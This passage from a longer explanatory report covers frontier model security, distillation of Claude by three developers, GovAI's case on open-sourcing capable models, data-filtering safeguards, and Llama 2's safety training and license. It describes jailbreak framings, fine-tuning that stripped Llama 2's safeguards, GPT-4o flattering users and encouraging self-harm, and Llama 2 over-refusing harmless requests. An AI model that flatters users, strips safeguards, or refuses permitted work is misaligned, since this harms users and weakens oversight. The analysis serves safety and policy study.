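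Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 security standard, which aimed to protect the model's weights from criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments. The measures included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting the data that could leave Anthropic's secure systems. The standard did not cover the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the standard falls somewhat short of that level. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous capabilities.

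Both companies were describing their own aims, and outsiders could not tell without an audit whether either had met them. RAND expected that adequate protection would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be" if AI improved quickly. The companies' public targets for 2025 were a partial response, because they were aimed largely at stopping criminals, while RAND's two highest security levels were meant to protect against states.

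### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor that cannot get a model's weights can still use distillation, as Stanford did for Alpaca. It needs only a decent model of its own and the stronger model's answers to train it on.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of secretly distilling Claude. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers used resellers who spread requests across many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

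DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student model worked solutions to learn from. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and its developer trains it toward the attempts that score well. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Copying of this kind may partly explain how followers stay so close to the frontier, although Anthropic did not estimate how much it had improved any of the three companies' models.

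Outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account, since it holds the logs. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, through internet addresses and request data that in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. Fortune (2026) reported that the three companies were accused of violating corporate law, but in its post Anthropic accused them only of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

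Critics of the accusation replied that distillation is ordinary practice, and that Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate" when a company makes smaller versions of its own models. They also pointed out that Anthropic had trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

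The doubt about scale matters more. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so training on Claude's answers can hardly account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do. But its 150,000 exchanges aren't negligible for the late stages of training, since Stanford researchers used only about 52,000 examples to make Alpaca. The case against MiniMax is stronger, because it had almost a hundred times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, concentrated on coding and tool use.

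Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it had long supported, because copying at scale takes chips too. The argument is incomplete because distillation also gives a developer with few chips of its own some of the benefit of the American company's chips, which generate the teacher model's answers.

Anthropic's safety argument, that a model built this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, is easier to accept. A developer that collects examples of Claude writing code will collect few examples of Claude refusing to help with an attack, so a model trained on them learns to write code without learning to refuse.

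A company can respond to distillation while it is happening, but it can't respond once someone has a copy of the weights. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect suspicious patterns, tightened its checks on the types of accounts fraudsters used most, and shared technical details with other developers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. These measures limit copying but don't end it, because the copying model is trained on answers that paying customers are supposed to receive. Structured access therefore protects a model less than the 2023 proposals suggested, since selling access lets others copy some of the model's abilities even if its weights stay secure.

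### Whether secure weights matter when rivals publish

RAND excluded public models from its study because guarding a particular copy is pointless once anyone can download the model. A similar argument could apply to a closed model if someone else is about to publish one as good. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. By that estimate, a thief who took today's best model would have it about four months before an open-weight model matched it.

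There are reasons to think the gain would be larger. Companies test their newest models for weeks or months before releasing them, and a thief could take one that nobody outside has seen. The thief would also be the only outsider with the model. When a developer publishes weights, defenders can search them for the vulnerabilities that attackers will look for, but after a secret theft they wouldn't know they needed to. A rival with stolen weights could also generate as much training material as its computing power allowed, and the original developer couldn't stop it by closing accounts. That would probably shorten the lag for everyone who later downloaded the rival's models.

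Protecting weights does less to stop a competitor from working out how to build a similar model. A later RAND report extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Weights can be kept in a few guarded places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, and RAND judged it far harder to contain. Engineers can legally take some of it with them when they change jobs.

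The security measures in SL3 and SL4 also slow down research, because fewer people can work with the weights and they must use restricted tools. That delay seems justified for a model with abilities that no open model has, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a lead of a few months to fix flaws. It is not justified for a model that only matches what people can already download. A developer that plans to publish its weights in six months has good reason to guard them until then but almost none afterwards.

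## GovAI's report on open-sourcing highly capable models

GovAI's report of September 29, 2023 examined whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. It had more than 20 authors, including Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the July paper on frontier regulation. They noted that not all of them endorsed every claim.

Seger and colleagues defined highly capable models, a category not limited to frontier models, as foundation models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often matching or beating a person. They used "open-source" loosely, for any model whose architecture and weights anyone could get free of charge. They knew that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the stricter software definition, had criticized Meta for calling Llama 2 open-source, but their subject was risk, and a license does little to stop someone who intends serious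 harm.

Their case has three parts:

1. Some highly capable models could make extreme harm possible, meaning significant physical harm or disruption of key functions of society.
2. Publishing the weights of such a model would probably help attackers more than defenders.
3. Developers have less risky ways to get much of what openness offers.

The claim about substitutes isn't strictly necessary, because a large enough danger could justify holding a model back even if nothing replaced the lost benefits. The other two claims are necessary. For example, if publication helped defenders more than attackers, holding a model back would make people less safe.

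The claim about extreme harm was a forecast, as in the July paper. Seger and colleagues cited biosecurity experts' tests of Anthropic's Claude, after which the company called the added danger "likely small today" but possibly real within two to three years. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, reports that in May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. The date fits the forecast, though Anthropic's statement is weaker than a finding that the model would give such help.

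### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance is the question of which side gains more when someone publishes a piece of knowledge or a tool. Seger and colleagues took their account of it from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, who wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2. Critics of the delay had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then tell everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lesson carried over to AI. The report reduced their framework to five factors:

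- Counterfactual possession: would attackers or defenders get the knowledge anyway?
- Capacity to absorb and apply it: can they understand it and put it to use?
- Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on a defense?
- Availability of solutions: does a good fix exist?
- Cost of spreading solutions: will the fix reach the people who need it?

Publishing a bug in a web browser tends to help defenders more than attackers, especially if the finder warned the browser's maker first. Attackers may well find the bug without help, since software has a steady supply of bugs and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Exploiting it takes some skill, or hardly any if someone publishes working attack code. But publication also shows other programmers where to look, and they can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely. The browser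 then updates itself over the internet.

Most attackers could not train a language model that gives real help with a serious crime, so publishing one gives them something new unless an equally good model is already available. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a release on the grounds that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. That is reasonable advice for a profession setting its own norms, but it is less useful to a government that can restrict only its own companies.

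A finished model is also easier to use than the findings of a research paper. Shevlane and Dafoe described a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a publication but could not have produced its contents. For model weights this zone is wide, because it includes everyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

Publication brings in more defenders, which is the factor most favorable to openness. But studying a large model takes expertise and computing power, and a solution may not exist. Seger and colleagues pointed out that developers often can't find the cause of a model's behavior, and that bias learned from training data may be impossible to remove entirely. Some of the weaknesses that AI exploits are human habits that nobody can patch, such as recognizing people by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive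 on the telephone. A system that detected fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would raise false alarms about ordinary ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good "in a significant fraction of cases". Seger and colleagues wrote that open-sourcing AI leans further toward offense than open-sourcing software does. That could be true even if open-sourcing AI helps defenders more than attackers overall. Their case needs the stronger claim that it helps attackers more, at least for the most dangerous models, and they supported this claim with reasoning, not measurements.

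The answer probably depends on the type of harm. Defenders can also use a model that is good at finding software bugs, and patch what it finds, so much of the browser example still applies. But they may have nothing comparable to a patch for a pathogen that a model helped someone make. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that there is still no vaccine for HIV.

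### Why some users would refuse a safety update

Fixes are also harder to spread for a model than for a browser, because a browser patch protects the person who installs it, while a model's safety update often removes an ability some users want to keep. Seger and colleagues added that these users may have a reason not to disclose risks they discover.

A developer that runs its model as a service can replace a faulty version without asking users to do so. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Elizabeth Seger, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more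 than 3 million times a month.

Users whom a flaw could hurt have a reason to want the fix, and they can take other precautions too. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and Nvidia advised organizations that run open-weight models to watch for newly reported flaws and to keep their own filters and access limits, which they can update faster than anyone can retrain a model. These measures reduce accidents and protect honest users from attackers, but neither they nor other users' updates stop people who run the model in order to misuse it.

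### How far developers can harden safeguards

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no existing method reliably prevented this. They saw one way around the problem, to keep the model from ever gaining the worrying ability. Stability AI had done this with later versions of Stable Diffusion, removing inappropriate images from the training data after users found the original safety filter easy to switch off.

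O'Brien and colleagues, from the open-model group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested the idea on language models. They trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the full dataset, and for the others a program searched the training documents for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small language model, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

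O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Multiple-choice questions can often be answered without knowing the subject, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

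In a more important test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Customizing models for harmless purposes also weakened the earlier safeguards but not the effect of filtering.

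This is good evidence that filtering works better than the methods developers had in 2023. O'Brien and colleagues were open about its limits. Ten thousand training steps is not many, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They thought that good training material might be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, but they had not tested this. A filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for example from a search engine, although a person who can find the information that way may not need the model. None of their defenses withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and tested only on written questions.

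Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues reported that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. From the work so far, they concluded that filtering is more durable when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. They left open whether it could work for hacking, where the knowledge attackers need is closely tied to the knowledge defenders need. This gap matters because the clearest jump in dangerous ability by 2026 was in cybersecurity.

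Another gap is specialized models, which Seger and colleagues left out of their definition, though they noted that researchers had shown how drug-development tools could help design chemical weapons. Developers usually publish the weights of biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses without hurting their performance on other tasks, and that the effect was larger in bigger models. It calls protecting open-weight models "an unsolved problem".

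Glarou and Jaggi (2026) have since tried to go beyond filtering in *DETER*. They trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly training it away from the unwanted knowledge, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows yet whether the gain holds at that size.

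Seger and colleagues' 2023 claim is therefore still true as worded. Casper and colleagues wrote that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make it expensive. The expense matters because it limits how many people can do it. A safeguard that stops everyone except well-funded teams removes much of the danger from casual misusers, until one of those teams publishes its altered copy.

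### Structured access and staged release as substitutes

Seger and colleagues wanted developers to offer some access to models they did not open-source. Structured access lets the developer filter requests, check who its customers are and watch for abuse. For researchers who need more than a chat window, the report recommended a "research API", which would let approved people fine-tune a model and study it in more depth without downloading the weights. Some could have a restricted download, though the report acknowledged the risk of leaks, and LLaMA had leaked earlier that year.

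Staged release gives the developer time to fix problems in a small version before offering a larger one. If many fixes are needed, the developer has learned that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, since users could remove the fixes. The report granted that staged release delays the benefits and, unless a regulator requires it of every developer, lets competitors take customers in the meantime.

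OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows another weakness. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version while OpenAI was still waiting, to prove that the delay was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, defended publishing his team's language model immediately, arguing that researchers needed such tools to guard against them. Students could afford to copy GPT-2 but not today's largest models. Even so, a developer acting alone can stage its release only until its rivals catch up.

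### The benefits of openness and what might replace them

Seger and colleagues examined three benefits that people claim for open-sourcing, and compared each with other ways of getting it.

The report distinguished simple bugs from complicated safety problems when it discussed evaluation by outsiders. A company can fix a glitch or a data leak itself and pay people who report one. Access to the weights helps much more with strange behavior that appears only after someone modifies a model, or months after release. As substitutes for open release, the report proposed independent auditors, professional teams that try to make a model misbehave, and rewards for members of the public who find safety problems. Each had been tried in some form, with modest early results. OpenAI's reward trial for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but the company said few of them went beyond what its own testers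 had found. That could mean that the testers were thorough, or that people with only a chat window can't examine a model very closely.

Seger and colleagues acknowledged that these substitutes have weaknesses. A company that chooses its own auditor may choose a friendly one. Independent researchers may do good work, but the company's permissions can still limit which questions they study. The report cited a team that wanted to measure the effect of one kind of training by comparing two of OpenAI's models, but gave up because it couldn't tell whether the two had the same starting point. Seger and colleagues suggested that governments might require audits and that a neutral body might decide who gets access to models.

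Substitutes for open release are least adequate for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model and needs nearly full access to the weights. Seger and colleagues replied in 2023 that interpretability methods were not yet good enough for the largest models, so keeping the weights closed did the field little harm. That argument has since weakened. Casper and colleagues wrote that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, also lists interpretability among the things an API alone can't support.

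The report found that openness advances AI most through new applications, because thousands of developers can adapt a model to needs its maker never thought of. However, its example was a language-teaching app built on ChatGPT, a closed model, so structured access can clearly support some of this too. The report's other substitutes for open-sourcing were plugins that the developer reviews before launch and large prizes for breakthroughs in safety research.

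Seger and colleagues expected openness to help much less with pushing the frontier, which takes money, data and people that open-source communities lack. They were right about volunteers, but they did not foresee how much open development would be done by well-funded companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which by 2026 were releasing weights only a few months behind the best closed models. Openness has therefore contributed more to progress than they estimated. They would not necessarily count this as a benefit, because they thought faster progress was good only if it helped beneficial uses more than harmful ones.

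*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that "democratizing" AI has several meanings, and that openness serves some better than others. It does most to let more people develop AI, since anyone with the skills can change a published model. It also helps more people use AI and share in the profits, because users don't have to pay the developer. It does least to give the public a say in major decisions about AI, including whether to publish a model. It can even strengthen the company that publishes, which can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

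To give the public a say, Seger and colleagues proposed citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with democratically chosen members, company charters that put public benefit alongside profit, and ordinary regulation. All of these except regulation depend on the companies' goodwill. The report mentions that Twitter had planned experiments in public deliberation before its sale, which seems to have ended them. Open release has an advantage here, because a new owner can't take back a published model. Someone who distrusts both the companies and their regulators will therefore find little in these proposals to replace open release. The report's better answer is that a downloadable model gives power to people who can use one, and most of the public can't.

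### The five recommendations

1. Certain highly capable models should stay unpublished, at least to begin with, because the risk would be too great, and both developers and governments should accept this.
2. Developers should base the decision on a rigorous risk assessment, which must cover what other people could turn the model into as well as the model they mean to publish.
3. Before publishing, developers should be clear about what they want openness to achieve and consider whether staged release, structured access or public deliberation could achieve it with less risk.
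4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out detailed standards for when to release each component, such as weights, training code and data.
5. Governments should oversee open-source models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, through liability law, regulation, licensing requirements or fines.

Seger and colleagues declined to recommend a particular mix of enforcement methods. They noted that courts can assign liability only after harm has happened, and would struggle to do so when a criminal used the developer's model to cause it. Regulation can stop a release beforehand, but it costs more to comply with, and large companies might influence it to their own advantage. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

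Seger and colleagues qualified their first recommendation in a footnote, writing that they did not claim existing models were already too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that it was prudent to assume the next generation could be capable enough to pose some extreme risks. These statements are compatible, since one can prepare for a danger without predicting it. But a reader who saw only the summary could easily take the report for a warning about the models that would follow GPT-4 and Llama 2. Seger and colleagues also expected that a model might become safe to publish later, as defenses improved.

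Z.ai, whose business includes publishing weights, later accepted much of this reasoning. Tse and colleagues cite the report in recommending staged release and structured access. Their framework sorts models into three zones. A developer publishes the weights of a green model, limits or stages the release of a yellow one, and holds back a red one. The developer must judge a model by the most dangerous version a capable team could make from it, so an open-weight model counts as too dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one would. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if a release only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, and they ask only for lighter checks on models well behind the frontier.

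## The Llama 2 release: safety testing and license terms

Supporters and opponents of open release both used Llama 2 to make their case. Meta published a long account of its safety work on the model, but it also released the model weights, which allowed others to undo that work.

Meta's technical paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), described two versions of each model. Meta trained the base version only to predict text, using two trillion tokens of public data. It then trained the chat version, Llama 2-Chat, to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Meta released both versions in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

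Meta had also trained a model with 34 billion parameters but delayed its release because it hadn't had time to red-team it (deliberately try to make it misbehave) enough. The delay is a small example of the kind of check before release that GovAI's researchers wanted, although Meta set the standard and judged the result itself.

### How Meta trained the chat models

Touvron and colleagues began safety training with a few thousand examples, for which annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer and then the answer the model should give. Most of the later training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compared several answers to a risky prompt and picked the safest. Meta trained a separate "reward model" to predict their choices, then used its scores to train the chat model toward higher-scoring answers.

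Meta used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The chat model's training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In testing, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. This method therefore depended heavily on people having tagged the right prompts.

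Meta also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of risky prompts, collected the answers, and trained the model to give the same answers without the instruction. Meta kept only the answers that the safety reward model scored higher than the originals.

To find out whether safety training made the model less useful, Touvron and colleagues trained six variants. Each was trained on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and anywhere from none to all of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data greatly improved the safety scores and left the average helpfulness score about the same, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. For example, it refused to give a recipe for a candy called "Christmas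 crack" because it mistook the candy for a drug.

### Red-teaming and the test for weapons

More than 350 people red-teamed the models, including employees, contractors and outside firms. They tried to get the models to help with crimes, human trafficking and drugs, and to produce sexual content, private information and bad medical or financial advice. Early models often produced harmful material if a tester asked for it as a song or a story, or phrased the request in positive language. Meta used the successful attacks as training data, and each new version rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked on the one before.

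Touvron and colleagues also measured how many successful prompts an expert tester could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45. This was a large improvement, but a tester could still succeed about once every two hours and 13 minutes using only the chat window.

Meta tested separately whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated." They gave no numbers and did not say who ran the tests or what the testers asked. They listed cybersecurity among the red-teamers' fields but not biology, chemistry or nuclear engineering, though the list may be incomplete.

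The difference between "marginal" and "mitigated" matters when a developer publishes a model's weights, because others can then fine-tune it. If the models contained little information that would help someone make a weapon, fine-tuning them to stop refusing would reveal little. If they contained such information and Meta had only trained them to withhold it, anyone could reverse that training. In its announcement, Meta (2023) described red-teaming only its fine-tuned models, and testing a model trained to refuse can easily underestimate how much of this information it contains. Two months later, Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess what others could turn a model into, but Meta's published account contains no such test.

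### The human safety evaluation

For the main comparison, Meta collected 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations meant to draw out unsafe answers. Three people rated each answer on a scale from 1, a severe safety violation, to 5, safe and very helpful. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three gave it a 1 or a 2. The raters agreed closely, with an average agreement score of 0.92 out of 1.

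Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was about the same as or lower than that of every other model tested. ChatGPT and Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, came next, followed by the open models MPT and Vicuna. Falcon did well partly because it tended to answer in only a sentence or two, which made its answers less likely to be unsafe but also less useful. All the models did worse in longer conversations. Llama 2-Chat was weakest on unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer.

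Touvron and colleagues warned that the prompts couldn't cover everything, that ratings are subjective, and that the content standards were "likely to be biased towards" their own models. Those models had been trained to meet the standards, while ChatGPT had been trained to meet OpenAI's. Meta had red-teamed its models only in English.

The result is fairly good evidence that ordinary users of Llama 2-Chat were no more likely to get a harmful answer than ordinary users of ChatGPT. But it doesn't cover people who modify the model first, which was the risk the GovAI researchers had in mind.

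### The base models

Meta published the base models alongside the chat models, so a person who wanted a chatbot that never refused did not have to undo the chat models' safety training. A base model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, but turning it into a chatbot takes little work. Someone could fine-tune a Llama 2 base model the way Stanford had made Alpaca and leave out any examples of refusal.

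On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model writes hateful text about social groups, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. The base model did slightly worse than the largest LLaMA, which scored 21.8%.

Touvron and colleagues thought this might be because they had chosen not to filter toxic material out of the training data. They gave three reasons for that choice: a model that has seen hate speech is better at detecting it, heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about minority groups, and a model trained on unfiltered data needed fewer examples to learn to behave safely. They told developers to add safety measures before deploying a base model.

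These are good reasons if the developer who downloads the model follows that advice, but they don't help against someone who intends harm. Meta had put its safety work into the stage that is easiest to reverse and skipped the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues later found more durable. But withholding the base models would have helped only a little, because removing the chat models' safety training was already cheap.

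### What the license could and could not enforce

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) let anyone use, copy, change and redistribute the models for free. Anyone who passed on a copy had to include the agreement. Meta provided the models "as is" and accepted no liability for the models' output. Most of the argument was about three other terms.

Clause 2 of the license required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, to ask Meta for permission to use Llama 2, which Meta could refuse for any reason. A company that passed the limit later did not need permission. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a way to lock out rivals such as ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

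Meta could probably enforce this clause more easily than any other. Very few companies were that large, all of them were well known, and a product built on Llama 2 with hundreds of millions of users would be hard to hide. But the clause did nothing for safety, since companies of that size could build their own models and were not the users critics worried about.

**The ban on using outputs (clause 1.b.v).** The license barred users from using Llama 2 or its answers to improve any other large language model. Anthropic, which later accused three Chinese companies of breaking a similar rule, had logs of what its customers had asked. Llama 2 ran on other people's computers, so Meta had no logs and would usually learn of a violation only if the developer published its methods. The ban therefore mostly restrained universities and law-abiding companies, including safety researchers who wanted to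 train one model on another's answers. It arguably did not cover people who found Llama 2's answers on the internet and had never used the model, because the agreement bound only those who accepted it or used or distributed the model itself.

Meta later gave up this position. The 2024 *Llama 3.2 Community License* kept the 700-million-user limit but no longer had the clause on outputs. According to AI News, by August 2026 Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM were backing an open letter that defended distillation.

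Clause 1.b.iv of the license required users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbade uses including terrorism, child exploitation, malware, weapons development, fraud, disinformation and passing off the model's text as a person's. The policy also forbade some uses that are often legal, such as military work, operating critical infrastructure, and anything involving controlled substances that posed a risk of injury.

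The penalty for breaking any of these terms was termination of the license, after which the user had to stop using the model and delete it. The agreement gave Meta no right to inspect users' computers, and Meta provided an email address for reporting violations. If Meta caught a company breaking the rules, it could threaten a lawsuit in California, and most companies would give in. Meta could do nothing against an anonymous user, and the terms were unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime.

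The policy also had no rule against removing the safety training. The license explicitly allowed people to modify the models, so someone who trained Llama 2-Chat to stop refusing requests would break the agreement only if they then used it for something the policy prohibited.

### The dispute over the name

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative asked it to stop. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected that the license broke two requirements of the Initiative's definition. The 700-million-user limit broke the rule against discriminating against persons or groups, and the acceptable use policy broke the rule against discriminating against fields of work.

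The Initiative argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will be valuable, and that Meta's ban covered areas, such as controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a model might do a lot of good. It also objected to requiring users to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. It did not dispute Meta's right to keep its models from competitors.

Groups that supported open models were divided over the release. EleutherAI praised the license as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company of spreading misinformation by calling the model open source, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. OpenUK (2023), a nonprofit representing the British open technology sector, backed the release under its new license on the day it came out. *The Mirage of Open-Source AI*, by the think tank Open Future,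 asked whether Meta's strategy was "open washing", or claiming the reputation of open source without meeting its standards.

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the limits in an interview with The Verge (2023) as a necessary balance between the benefits of sharing information and the possible cost to Meta's business. Her candid answer fits the user limit and the outputs ban well, but it doesn't explain the use policy, the only one of the three terms aimed at harm.

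The label mattered little to the argument about proliferation, because a fully open-source license would have let the same people download the same files.

### Supporters, critics and the protest

With the release, Meta (2023) published a statement of support signed by about 100 people. They wrote that open innovation brings scrutiny and trust, and that opening "today's Llama models" would let everyone benefit. Seven signatories worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others were executives at Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which sell the chips used to run such models. Professors from several continents and the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI also signed.

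The word "today's" made the statement easier to sign because signatories did not have to support publishing every future model. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests for Llama 2 in the first week, according to *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023), compared with about 100,000 for the first LLaMA in the five months since February.

On September 13, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held a private forum on AI with company leaders and advocates. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) gave four reasons for openness. He wanted American companies to set the technical standard before others did, and mentioned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also argued that Meta could build in safeguards, that outside scrutiny makes open software more secure, and that openness gives more people and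 businesses access.

The second reason was the weakest on proliferation. The safeguards Zuckerberg cited included filters that cloud providers add to the systems "most people will actually use". Most people do use systems with safeguards, but the proliferation argument is about the few who don't.

Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told the same forum that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing Llama 2's safety controls, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to the Press Herald. Harris's demonstration supports the claim that the safety training was easy to remove, which few people disputed. Neither man's remark settled whether the model's answer would have helped anyone more than existing sources did.

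Zuckerberg also told the senators that Meta's leaders were "not zealots" about openness and did not open-source everything. He said Meta would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence. He and the GovAI researchers both accepted that a developer should hold back a sufficiently capable model, but they disagreed about how capable a model had to be and who should decide.

The most direct opposition came on Friday, September 29, the day GovAI published its report, when protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco. They demanded that Meta stop publishing model weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation", according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The organizer, Holly Elmore, objected that Meta, unlike other leading AI companies, planned to keep releasing weights. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*,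 a repost of an IEEE Spectrum report, contrasted their view with that of people who thought openness was the only way to make AI trustworthy.

The protesters had a better case against Meta's policy of releasing model weights than against Llama 2 itself. They called the sharing of weights "fundamentally unsafe", but there was little evidence that Llama 2 could cause a catastrophe. A company that plans to publish every model it makes will publish a dangerous one if it ever makes one, so it was reasonable to object before that happened.

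### Meta's later releases

Meta kept making the case for open models over the next year and a half. In March 2024 Meta (2024) told the US government, which was seeking views under Biden's executive order, that open models would make American technology the standard for developers worldwide, and that federal agencies were already building tools on Llama 2. Fortune (2024) reported that Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, that December called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world with "an API for intelligence" and said AI would progress in the coming decades only if developers took the open route.

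Meta's licenses stayed restrictive. The Open Source Initiative complained again about the Llama 3 models in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. A later post on its forum pointed out that the Llama 4 license excluded Europeans from using the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, without publishing its weights. Axios described it as Meta's first model under Alexandr Wang, who had signed the 2023 statement of support as head of the data company Scale AI. Meta was now doing what Paluri had called ridiculous, but Zuckerberg's 2023 remarks had left room for keeping a very capable model closed. A company that had spent billions on a model would also have commercial reasons to keep it closed.

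On August 10, 2026, Meta again released a model with open weights, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models, the Hindustan Times reported. By then Meta was deciding model by model whether to release weights, much as Seger and colleagues had recommended, but no outside body had a say in the decisions. Developers who had built on Llama could keep their existing models but had no assurance that Meta would publish the next one.

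## What counts as open source, and why legal exemptions depend on it

Whether Meta was right to call Llama 2 open source matters in European law, though it made no difference to what a criminal could do with the model. The EU's AI Act lifts some duties from developers who release a model under a "free and open-source licence". But the Act does not define "open source", as the law firm Orrick noted in *The EU AI Act* (2024), so the European Commission, the EU's executive, has some freedom to interpret the term.

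### From software to models

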